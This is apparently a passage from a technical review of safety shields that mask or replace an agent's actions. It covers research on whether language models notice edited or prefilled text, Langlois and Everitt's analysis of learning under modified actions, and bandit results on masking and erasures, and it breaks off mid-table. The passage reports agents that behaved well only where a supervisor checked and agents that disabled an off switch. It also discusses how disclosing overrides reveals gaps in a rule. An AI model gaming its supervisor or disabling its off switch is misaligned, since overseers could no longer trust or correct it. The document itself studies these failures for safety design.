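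They also found that Llama-3.1-70B internally represents how unlikely the latest input token was. When they artificially strengthened this representation, the model's next predictions became more uncertain. So an unlikely entry in a model's own output can leave a measurable signal inside the network and affect what the model does next.

Models rarely report correctly that their output was changed, even when the change affects their later predictions. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 open-weight models, with 10,100 trials each, by replacing the word "the" with a random word such as "canoe" while the model was writing. This is close to what a silent substituting shield does, since the model has to continue from a choice it did not make. All 19 models found the tokens after a replacement more surprising. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that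 a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been switched. Models that commented on the odd word usually blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. An in-context learner would then carry that false explanation forward in its transcript.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models directly whether they could recognize a *prefill*, which is text that someone else places in the model's side of a conversation as if the model had written it. They used GPT-5 to generate 1,527 distinct, harmless questions with two options, such as tea or coffee, and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options as the beginning of the model's reasoning,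 the beginning of its answer, or a complete earlier answer. After the model had continued, they asked whether all of its earlier text was its own, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

When the inserted text opposed its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were. It never mistook its own text for an insertion. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing. With the strongest prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the edits to its reasoning.

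The 95% figure overstates how well Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the edit itself. The researchers could not insert hidden reasoning through the interface, so they put it in a visible block at the start of the reply. In 97% of its explanations for flagging such replies, the model mentioned unusual structure, mainly the visible marker that opens a reasoning block. It seldom writes this marker when it answers casual questions.

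Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model went back to its usual answer, which was largely independent of detection. With edited reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 reverted in 49% of trials, and in about half of those it did not flag the edit. When the researchers inserted the beginning of its answer, it flagged the text but followed it anyway in 28% of trials. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and reversion was 0.08.

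A model that returns to its usual answer may do so because it prefers that answer, not because it detected the inserted text. Whether the text opposed the model's preference strongly predicted reversion in all eight models, which supports this reading. Detection in the Claude models depended more on whether the text was in their own style. Likewise, an agent under a silent shield could propose its original action again at the next step without having noticed the replacement.

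G. and Lindsey found a similar separation inside Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of the answer. The report depended on a comparison between the topic the model had planned when it read the question and the topic of the text. When they overwrote the stored plan with one that matched the inserted text, the model almost always stopped reporting the insertion. The part of this change that affected the report was entirely outside the network's representation of surprise. The model's reaction to unlikely text and its report about that text therefore come from different mechanisms, so evidence of one isn't evidence of the other.

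### What else detection rates measure

In longer transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that formatting and task success might also make a model appear to recognise its own work. Their software had inserted hidden tags into messages written by GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for disowning the messages. When the researchers removed the tags, the rates changed substantially. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim transcripts in which the agent had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

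A shield's fallback action often makes no progress, so a model that attributes a failed step to the shield may be responding to the failure rather than to the replacement. It could also attribute its own failed actions to the shield when the shield did not intervene.

To remove these differences, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one of the assistant's turns replaced. They scored each model by how often it rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80. But when the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned a replacement, and they did so rarely.

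Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found weaker abilities in four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the reasoning records and warned the models that this might have happened. Accuracy was generally only a little above the 50% expected by chance, and without the warning it was at chance. On two of three question sets, most results were not significantly better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. The models did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, so they were probably looking for oddities in the text rather than recognising their own reasoning.

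One of their results resembles the difference between a replaced action and a masked one. The researchers told the models that exactly one step had changed and asked them to find it. On one set of questions, the models located an inserted, irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted step in only a few percent. An agent may also find a gap in its history harder to spot than an odd entry, though nobody has tested this with actions.

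Newer models are much better at recognising who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which system wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They rarely named the exact model, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

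This experiment measured authorship of whole texts, not the detection of edits, but style was also an important cue in the experiments on inserted text. Current models may therefore detect insertions more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Testing this directly is difficult because, as Napa and colleagues note, the providers of the strongest closed models do not let outside researchers insert text into the models' reasoning.

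### From edited text to replaced tool calls

A shield on a language agent usually replaces a tool call, not the prose. A call that lists the files in a folder has a fixed form and only a few words, so it has hardly any style to recognise. On the grid, "stay" has none. The ability that Desai and colleagues measured may therefore help little in either case.

On the other hand, a language agent often writes down what it is about to do. If it writes that it will delete a file and the history then shows a call that lists the folder, the two conflict. Such a conflict might be easier to notice than a change in wording, since G. and Lindsey's Llama detected inserted text by comparing it with a plan. But G. and Lindsey did not test their models where the model's own text alternates with tool results. Wang and colleagues used coding transcripts with many tool calls, but they compared whole transcripts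 by different models, not single calls that a shield replaced. Detection rates for edited text therefore give no reliable estimate for replaced calls, which could be easier or harder to detect.

### How much to disclose

The case for disclosing overrides is that the agent can learn correctly only if it can tell which actions were its own. If overrides aren't marked, it either ignores the information in the shield's choices or treats some of its own choices as expert advice. It may also invent a cause for an override, as the models in Cetoli's experiment did, and base later decisions on that explanation.

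A general warning is a poor substitute for marks on individual actions. When Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its text might come from someone else, detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points. But in the trials with a complete earlier answer, the model also departed from 12% of unaltered answers, up from 1% without the warning. An agent told only that overrides sometimes happen could similarly start to doubt its own past choices.

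The argument against disclosure is that it shows the agent the rule's limits. How much it shows depends on the form of disclosure. In the earlier steering example, where the safe range is −0.2 to 0.6, a visible mask shows both limits at once. A shield that projects a proposal of 1 onto 0.6 and records both values reveals the upper limit in one attempt, whereas a bare refusal shows only that 1 is too high.

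On the grid, this is an advantage because the rule forbids exactly what is dangerous, so a complete map helps the agent. It becomes a problem when the rule covers only part of the harm. If a shield blocks a list of destructive commands but misses others with the same effect, a full list of what it blocks also shows what it allows. An agent that pursues reward may then shift towards the commands the shield misses simply because they still succeed, and a penalty for overrides can strengthen this tendency.

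Wang and colleagues raise a related concern about AI control, a family of safety methods that assume a model may be untrustworthy. Some of these methods edit or replace the model's output, and a model that recognises the changes gains information about how its overseers work.

Applying a mask without telling the agent hides such information only for a while. If the agent would otherwise choose an action half the time, the action's absence is clear after about ten draws, so a silent mask hides least about the limits the agent reaches most often. Experiments suggest that many models wouldn't notice the absence, but a designer can't count on that as models improve.

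When the rule has gaps, a reasonable compromise is to mark each action the shield chose without giving the reason. The mark lets the agent choose between the two formulas of Ortega and colleagues, and it reveals one forbidden action at a time instead of the whole boundary. If the rule matches the danger exactly, as on the grid, there is little reason to withhold the full list of forbidden actions.

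## What the agent has learned when the rule changes or is lifted

An operator can change a shield's rule while the agent is running by correcting the map, forbidding another command or switching the shield off. The agent's next actions depend on how it treated the old rule. It may have *ignored* the rule, proposing the same actions as it would without a shield. It may have come to *rely* on the rule, so that it behaves well only while the shield is in place. Or it may have learned to *steer around* the rule by favouring states and actions where the shield interferes less.

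### Four ways of learning under modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed these responses with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one function to the usual model, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. For a mask, this function is

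P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of the allowed actions. For a fixed fallback, P_A moves the probability of the forbidden actions to the fallback. The definition therefore covers both masking and substitution. It also covers a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several common training objectives lead to the same best policy. Once something modifies the actions, they can lead to different ones. Three of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt studied estimate Q(s, a), the long-term reward from executing a in state s:

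Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and s′ is the next state. The algorithms differ in which next action a′ they use:

| Objective | Algorithm | Next action a′ | Response to the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The action with the highest estimate | Ignores it |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | A draw from the agent's own policy | Ignores it |
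| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The action the environment received | Allows for later overrides, but not for an override of the present action |
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None, because the algorithm compares whole policies by total reward | Adapts fully |

For Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, P_A does not appear in the formula, so the solution is the best policy for the environment without a shield. Empirical Sarsa credits each executed action with its true outcome, but the value it gives to the next state includes the overrides there. It can therefore learn to avoid states where the shield reduces its reward, but still propose a forbidden action whenever it reaches one. Its equations sometimes have no solution.

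The convergence proofs for these three algorithms assume that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A strict shield breaks this assumption because it never lets the agent execute a forbidden action. Q-learning's estimate for that action then stays at its starting value. If the starting value is high, Q-learning also overrates the states that lead to the one where the action is forbidden.

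### What the agents did under supervision

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and a random event reverses its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit the flaw. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

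Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

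An agent that always worked honestly in reality would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies got a higher reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

Whether ignoring modifications is safe depends on the task. In a second task, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In a third task, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

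The researchers note that Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it had selected before the modification. The randomness would then look like part of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a shield. If the agent learns from its proposals, a forbidden proposal a leads to the next state s′ with probability

Σ r(b | s) · T(s, b, s′), summed over the allowed actions b

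where r is the probability of each replacement and T describes the real environment. So for Q-learning, recording the executed action makes the agent ignore the shield, and recording the proposal makes it adapt.

Some of Langlois and Everitt's claims about incentives rely on causal diagrams. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, redrew the main diagram because the original could suggest that the agent sees each modification before deciding. They also showed that this kind of diagram can mislead when it omits dependencies between its parts. This criticism does not affect the results about which algorithms ignore modifications, because those results come from the equations.

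### Which objective a frozen learner resembles

All of these results concern algorithms that update stored values or policy parameters. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this test, a conventional policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, although the process that trained it is. An in-context learner can pass the test with frozen weights, provided its history includes the changed effects. Its response to a shield therefore depends on its pretraining and its history. The claims below are inferences from these two facts, because no experiment has compared frozen learners trained with different objectives.

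If the network was pretrained without a shield, pretraining did not train it to avoid or deceive one, and its response should depend mainly on what the history records. If the history contains only executed actions, the learner can estimate what each of them does but gets no sign that its proposals are being replaced, so it should ignore the rule, like Q-learning. If the history contains only proposals, the shield looks like part of the environment, and the learner should move away from proposals that earn little.

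The pretraining method matters more if the shield was present during pretraining. Duan and colleagues' RL² selects weights by the total reward over a series of episodes. With a shield in those episodes, this method comes closest to reward maximisation, so the network could learn to rely on a useful fallback or to avoid triggering one that lowers reward. Pretraining with a critic matches reward maximisation less closely, because the critic's choice of next action can bring back the blind spots of Q-learning or Empirical Sarsa.

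Algorithm distillation trains a network to copy another algorithm's behaviour, so a network distilled from Q-learning may be as insensitive to the shield as Q-learning is. If a network is trained by Lee and colleagues' method on labels that give the best action regardless of the rule, it will tend to propose forbidden actions. If the labels give the best allowed action, it will tend to follow the rule, even after it is lifted.

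### Training with the shield or adding it later

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared agents that trained under a shield (pre-shielding) with agents that received one only after training (post-shielding). Koenighofer and colleagues use the same terms for shields that act before and after the agent chooses, a difference in timing that these results don't measure.

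Agents that had trained under the shield generally did better. In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The average cost was 6,912 for the agent trained under the shield and 11,371 for an agent that trained without it and then had its forbidden actions replaced at random. Choosing replacements for low cost gave 10,768, and following the agent's own preferences gave 11,493, so the replacement rule mattered much less than whether the agent had trained with the shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained alone may settle on an unsafe strategy that the shield then keeps interrupting. An in-context learner might make up part of the difference after deployment if its history includes the interruptions.

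The reverse mismatch is more dangerous. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), robots learned with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, while a filter corrected their unsafe movements. When the researchers removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had corrected unsafe proposals before they could cause collisions, so the critic could overrate them. It had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data did not show how to recover from one.

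Gadipudi and colleagues then trained the policy only on executed actions and added artificial near-collision states, each labelled with the filter's correction. With local sensing, these robots had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter. When they observed the whole scene, they still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting, which had three robots and four obstacles.

An agent's reliance on a safety filter is less of a problem if the filter stays in place after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that agents may grow dependent on a filter, but treats this as harmless when the filter also runs at deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a suitable filter can eventually reach the same performance as training that takes the safety constraints into account. In *Turning Safety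 into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and deployment, and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

### How training without masks suppresses allowed actions

Leaving the mask out of training can make an agent avoid an action even where it is allowed. Zabounidis and colleagues call this *valid action suppression*. Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor and descend a staircase at the end. "Descend" achieves nothing in the corridor, so each update there lowers the score the network gives it. The network uses many of the same weights for the corridor and the staircase, so the score at the staircase also falls before the agent first reaches it.

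For a simplified network, they prove that the action's probability p at the unvisited state satisfies

p ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression accumulated over training. The result assumes that the action is worse than some allowed alternative in every visited state, and that the network represents the visited and unvisited states similarly. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 0.023, and a K of 5.5 pushes it below 0.0001.

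About this much suppression occurred in the game Craftax. Without masks, the probability of "descend" at staircases fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With masks, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. Adding a bonus for varied actions limits the fall but does not prevent it. The unmasked agents recovered, and their best final return was 43.9, close to the masked agents' 45.6, so the main harm was lost training time.

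Training with masks avoids suppression, but a network that must later work without the true mask has to learn to predict it. With predicted masks, the return was 43.2 when training weighted each prediction error by how much it would change the policy, but only 21.2 with a common weighting that concentrates on hard cases.

For a learner with frozen weights, the risk of suppression arises in pretraining. Penalizing every override would make forbidden actions worse than the alternatives, as the proof assumes, and could train the network to give them low probability even where they are safe. If the network gives an action a probability of 0.0001, the action will rarely enter the history, so the learner will get little evidence that could correct the low probability.

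### A rule that changes partway through the history

The three-armed bandit illustrates a rule change during deployment. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and arm C with probability 0.4. Suppose arm A does so with probability 0.9 and the learner already has a good estimate for B.

A new rule may forbid an arm that has done well. In this example, the learner always picks the arm with the highest estimate, and it has played A 50 times and received 45 rewards when the rule forbids A. Under a mask, it switches to B at once. Under a shield that substitutes C and records only executed actions, A's estimate stays at 0.88, so the learner proposes A in every round and the shield executes C instead. The learner loses 0.2 reward per round for as long as the rule lasts. A's good record is enough to cause this, even without an exploration bonus.

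If the history records only proposals, C's rewards slowly lower A's average. After k overrides, the estimate is (46 + 0.4k) / (52 + k), which falls below 0.6 after about 75 overrides. A paired record shows the change immediately, but a learner that averages over the whole history needs nearly as long to adjust unless it gives recent entries more weight.

Now suppose the shield forbids A from the start and later lifts the rule. A mask leaves no data on A, so the learner has to explore it. As before, Thompson sampling proposes A in 40% of rounds, and a single reward raises A's estimate to 0.67. A learner that never explores stays with B, because A's estimate is still 0.5.

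Replacing a forbidden action leaves the same gap in the data if the record shows only the action that was executed. If the record shows only the action the agent proposed, A may instead be credited with the payoff of the fallback, C. After ten overrides and four rewards from C, Thompson sampling proposes A in only about 10% of rounds. A then needs about eight more plays at its true payoff before its average overtakes B's.

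| Shield and record | After A becomes forbidden | After A becomes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Plays B at once | Proposes A in 40% of rounds |
| Substitution, execution-only | Keeps proposing A and receives C | Proposes A in 40% of rounds |
| Substitution, proposal-only | Switches to B after about 75 overrides | Proposes A in about 10% of rounds at first |

The second column describes the learner that always picks the highest estimate, and the third describes Thompson sampling.

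The same gap in the data becomes dangerous if someone removes the shield while A is still harmful. A masked learner has no evidence against A and may explore it. A record that lists only proposed actions is worse in one respect, because it shows A as an arm with a modest payoff and no sign of harm.

Disclosure helps most when a rule ends. A new restriction causes failed proposals that a suitable record can show, but when a rule is lifted, the agent gets no evidence of the change until it tries the action again. A list of allowed actions solves this without a special message, because the action reappears on the list. But if the history or a text memory still describes the action as forbidden, a language agent may keep avoiding it until it is told that the rule has ended.

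### Old evidence in a changed world

Run and Ding describe this as a problem of *context validity*. An entry in the history, whatever its age, is valid if using it leads to better decisions in the present environment than ignoring it. Lifting a shield doesn't change the environment, so records of executed actions remain accurate. But records of overridden steps that show only the proposed action become misleading at once. The agent should discard or reinterpret those entries and keep the rest.

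In-context learners can cope with some unannounced changes. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), researchers changed an agent's map after 30 episodes, moving the holes, the start and the goal. Performance dropped and then recovered almost to its earlier level, as the agent gave more weight to recent experience. But an agent on a new map soon finds that its old habits fail, whereas those habits still work after a rule is lifted. Giving more weight to recent experience also would not make an agent retry an action it had stopped proposing.

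*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can achieve the best possible rate of regret in bandit problems that change over time. If the total amount of change is bounded, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Regret is measured against the best action at each moment, so adapting slowly increases it. The proof shows what a suitably trained transformer can do, but leaves open how a network pretrained on unchanging tasks would behave.

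Run and Ding recommend measuring how long an agent takes after a change to regain a set fraction of the best possible performance. They also recommend testing each memory method on one case where old evidence should be dropped and one where it becomes useful again. Lifting a rule and later restoring it would provide both cases.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a lifted rule. A simulated drone flew among ten moving aircraft, using a recurrent network to remember what it could no longer see. A supervisor took over the steering for one or two seconds and then handed control back. The standard network's input included the executed actions but not whether the network or the supervisor had chosen them. The researchers compared each interrupted flight with an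 uninterrupted one that began identically, and excluded cases with a collision during or just after the override.

The override made later flying worse partly through its effect on the network's memory. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one, the collision rate rose by 4.6%, although the drone's position had not changed. Clearing the memory when the network regained control made collisions more frequent, because it also erased useful information about the traffic. By analogy, deleting an in-context learner's whole history when a rule ends would probably do more harm than good.

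In three networks that also received their own last proposal and a flag for overrides as input, the collision rate after handback was between 4% and 6%, down from 15%. The standard network had also trained with overrides, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. However, the new networks processed the added inputs through separate components, which may account for some of the gain.

This is the best available evidence for a paired record with marks, although the drone was remembering traffic within one flight rather than learning a new task over many episodes. Long overrides did the most damage. With a single 20-step override, the interrupted flight failed and its uninterrupted match succeeded in 48% of all pairs. With four overrides of five steps each, this happened in about 30% of pairs. Conrad and colleagues suggest that short periods of normal control let the network partly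 realign its memory before the next override.

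## How each choice affects the cost of exploration

An agent explores by using limited resources to try actions whose results it does not yet know. A shield can hinder this in four ways. The agent may make *wasted proposals*, which the shield rejects. It may lose *environment steps* to fallback actions. Rejected proposals, messages and lists may take up space in the *history* that better evidence could have filled. The agent may also *never try* some allowed actions, perhaps including the best one.

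### What one forbidden action costs

Suppose the agent in SafeDarkRoom stands at (5, 5), where "right" is forbidden, and gives "right" a probability of 0.5. The average costs per executed step are:

| Shield | Wasted proposals | Steps spent on fallbacks | Added to the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on the outputs | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| List of allowed actions, if the agent obeys it | 0 | 0 | The list, at every step |
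| Silent resampling | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Refusal with a free retry | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | Each refused proposal and its message |
| Fallback of "stay" | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing extra, but half of the entries come from the shield |

A wasted proposal takes almost no compute when the agent is a small network on a grid, but it takes more when a language model reasons at length before each proposal. A lost step always matters, because an episode has only 30 steps.

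Storing refused proposals can also push earlier episodes out of the history the agent can read. SCARED can read 1,500 steps, enough for all 50 episodes in a room. If the system also stored one refused proposal per step, 50 full episodes would produce 3,000 entries, and by the end the agent could read only the last 25 episodes.

A list of allowed actions takes up space in the context even when the agent would not have proposed a forbidden one. Thirty commands of six tokens each add 180 tokens per step. If a refused proposal and its message take 60 tokens, refusals use fewer tokens than the list when there are fewer than three per step. The system can delete old lists to save space, but then the history no longer shows which actions were available earlier.

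The fourth cost has no fixed price per step. Bandit theory measures it through regret.

### Masking as a bandit with sleeping arms

In a *sleeping bandit*, only some of the K arms are available in each round, and the learner sees which ones before it chooses. This is what a visible mask does. Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, study a hard version in which an adversary picks both the available arms and their losses. They measure regret separately for each arm, over the rounds in which that arm was available. If at most A arms are available per round, their algorithms keep this regret to the order of

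√(T · A · ln K)

over T rounds. The best earlier bound was K times larger. The total number of arms matters only through its logarithm, so masked arms add very little. If a mask hides 90 of 100 arms, the bound falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

When the availability of actions is random, the known guarantees are weaker. *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (2020) proves a regret bound of order K²√T, ignoring logarithms, while the best known lower bound is of order √(KT).

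These algorithms take the set of available arms as input. Their guarantees therefore do not apply to a frozen network whose actions are masked but whose input does not include the mask.

Nguyen and Mehta also prove that for any algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret, there is a problem in which one arm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds it was available. With 10,000 rounds and 100 arms, 10 of them available at a time, the bound is about 680, leaving out constant factors. An arm available in only 100 rounds can have a regret of at most 100, so the algorithm can ignore it and still meet the bound. An action that a shield rarely allows may be neglected in the same way, even if it is the best choice whenever it is allowed.

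### Silent replacement as a lost message

Silent substitution resembles a bandit in which the learner's instructions sometimes fail to arrive. Hanna, Karakas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures*, imagine a learner that sends its choices by radio to a device such as a drone. Each message has a probability e of getting lost, an event they call an *erasure*. The device then repeats the last arm it received. The learner sees the reward but not whether its message arrived. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case regret is of order

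√(KT) + K/(1 − e)

The first term is the usual one for learning about K arms. The second is there because a message takes 1/(1 − e) attempts on average to get through, and at least one must get through for each arm. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 316. The second is only 20 if half of the messages are lost and 100 if 90% are.

A learner has to allow for erasures to do this well. The simplest method of Hanna and colleagues sends each instruction many times (27 times for 10,000 rounds and e = 0.5) and uses only the last reward. A better method switches arms rarely and discards the first half of the rewards from each run of the same arm.

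A learner that ignores erasures credits rewards to the wrong arms. It may then discard the best arm early and lose reward in every later round, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, T. Hanna, Karakas and colleagues found linear regret when they ran standard algorithms with several devices (*Multi-Agent Bandit Learning through Heterogeneous Action Erasure Channels*, 2023).

The device's default action matters as well. Hanna and colleagues considered a device that plays a random arm after an erasure, much like a shield with a random replacement. If μ_a is the average payoff of arm a and M is the average over all arms, choosing a yields

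(1 − e) · μ_a + e · M

The best arm still looks best, so the learner can find it, but finding it does not help in rounds with erasures. (The paper states that the gaps between arms do not change, but this formula shrinks them to 1 − e times their original size.) The same holds for a fixed default. If the best arm yields 0.6, the default yields 0.4 and e is 0.1, even a learner that knows the best arm loses 0.02 per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds. Repeating the last arm avoids this loss, because the device keeps playing the best arm once the learner has settled on it.

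Karakas, Hanna and colleagues (2025) prove in *Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* that telling the learner about each erasure does not improve the order of the worst-case regret. Their proof uses K possible problems, in each of which a different arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. If each message is erased with probability e, only about K/4 messages arrive in the first K/(4(1 − e)) rounds, so the device has not played most of the arms. The learner may therefore not know which arm gives the reward, even if it knows exactly which messages were lost.

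The notices permit a simpler algorithm, Stop-on-Success, which repeats an instruction until it arrives and then continues as a standard algorithm would. With e = 0.5, this takes two attempts on average instead of 27, and the algorithm does not require the value of e in advance.

### A rule blocks the same action every time

Erasures are random and affect all arms equally. But under a fixed rule, e is effectively 1 for a forbidden arm and 0 for an allowed one. The term K/(1 − e) then becomes infinite, and Stop-on-Success would repeat the forbidden proposal forever.

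Disclosing a fixed rule is more valuable than the result of Karakas and colleagues suggests, because notice of an erasure concerns a single round, whereas notice of a fixed rule also applies to every later round in the same state. Suppose m of the K arms are forbidden and the learner understands that a refusal is permanent. It wastes at most one round on each forbidden arm, so its regret is of order √((K − m)T) + m. A visible mask would save it only the m rounds. If the shield instead uses a fixed fallback and records only executed actions, the learner can keep proposing the same forbidden arm, and its regret becomes linear.

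On the grid, each of the 25 obstacles has at most four neighbouring cells, so at most 100 moves are forbidden. If the agent tried each of these moves once and lost a step every time, it would lose about 7% of its 1,500 steps. If it learned that a blocked cell is blocked from every side, it would lose at most 25 steps, or less than 2%. It would probably lose most of these steps in the early episodes, when it has learned the least.

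Some shields are closer to the erasure model. A human reviewer may approve a request on one occasion and reject it on another, and a rate limit may block a command only when the system is busy. Retrying makes sense in these cases, because a learner that treated every refusal as permanent would give up allowed actions.

### Replacements that depend on hidden information

A shield may also choose replacements using information the learner lacks. In bandits with noncompliance, which cover this case, a learner that credits each outcome to the treatment the patient actually took can lose its regret guarantees.

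In an example from *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, healthy patients always take a treatment, and less healthy patients take it only if the learner prescribes it. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Suppose the groups are equally large, and without treatment the healthy patients score 1 and the others 0. If the learner prescribes the treatment to everyone, the treated patients average (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.25. When it doesn't prescribe the treatment, only less healthy patients go untreated, and they average 0. A learner that attributes each outcome to the treatment actually taken therefore estimates that the harmful treatment is better than no treatment.

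A shield can cause the reverse error. If it brakes only in dangerous situations, braking will often coincide with low rewards, and a learner that cannot see the danger may come to avoid braking.

One of the paper's hybrid algorithms runs three learners and uses a fourth to learn which of them to follow. One of the three credits the prescribed treatment, another credits the treatment taken, and the third credits a treatment only when the two match. In simulations based on data from a stroke trial, the best such hybrid saved 9.2 more patients than random assignment, while the best learner that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more than random assignment. Information about executed actions can thus reduce losses during exploration, although the gain here was modest.

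How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on how long the rule will last. Della Penna (2026) separates two goals in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* The learner may want to find the best recommendation for a system that will keep overriding it, or to learn the effect of each treatment because it will later control the treatment directly. The two goals coincide only if people follow every recommendation.

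In one of Della Penna's examples, a clinician can tell which of two treatments will work for a patient, but the learner cannot. The learner can make a recommendation that leaves the decision to the clinician, which always succeeds, while giving every patient the same treatment succeeds half the time. Similarly, an agent under a well-informed shield might do best by deliberately proposing a forbidden action and letting the shield choose.

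For the second goal, exploration under a fixed rule may be useless, because the agent cannot learn the payoff of an arm that the shield never plays, however much data it collects. Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, checks whether it can reliably work out the treatments' payoffs from the rewards that follow each recommendation. If it cannot, it reports that the payoffs may lie anywhere in their range.

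### Masks, penalties and replacements in trained agents

Experiments on agents that update their weights show how exploration becomes less efficient as the number of actions grows. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a strategy game on maps from 4 by 4 to 24 by 24 cells. For each order, the agent had to select a cell containing one of its units, and usually only two cells qualified. A random selection is then valid with probability 1/8 on the smallest map and 1/288 on the largest. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so an agent that selected cells at random on the largest map would never select a valid unit in half of its episodes.

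Agents with a mask reached the full return of 40 on every map and found their first reward within about 400 of the 500,000 training steps. Other agents had no mask and instead received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. On the smallest map, the agents with a penalty of 0.01 also reached 40. On the three larger maps, none of the penalties led to an average return above 1. On the 10 by 10 map, the agents without a mask took between about 7,900 and 17,200 steps to find their first reward.

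On the 10 by 10 map, agents trained with any penalty above 0 for invalid actions had stopped selecting invalid units by the end of training, but their average return was at most 0.5. They had learned to avoid errors without finding the actions that earn reward, so the number of rejected proposals is a poor measure of how well an agent explores.

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, returns fell and the agents again wasted proposals on invalid actions. They selected an invalid unit about 64 times per episode on the smallest map and 150 times on the largest. They still did far better on the three larger maps than the agents trained with penalties.

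This experiment compares a mask with invalid actions that simply fail. Krasowski and colleagues, as described earlier, compared masking with replacement and projection. The table shows average rewards in their drone task for three of the five learning algorithms, trained on proposals without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better, and the percentages give the share of steps in which the shield intervened:

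| Algorithm | No shield | Random replacement | Safe controller as fallback | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
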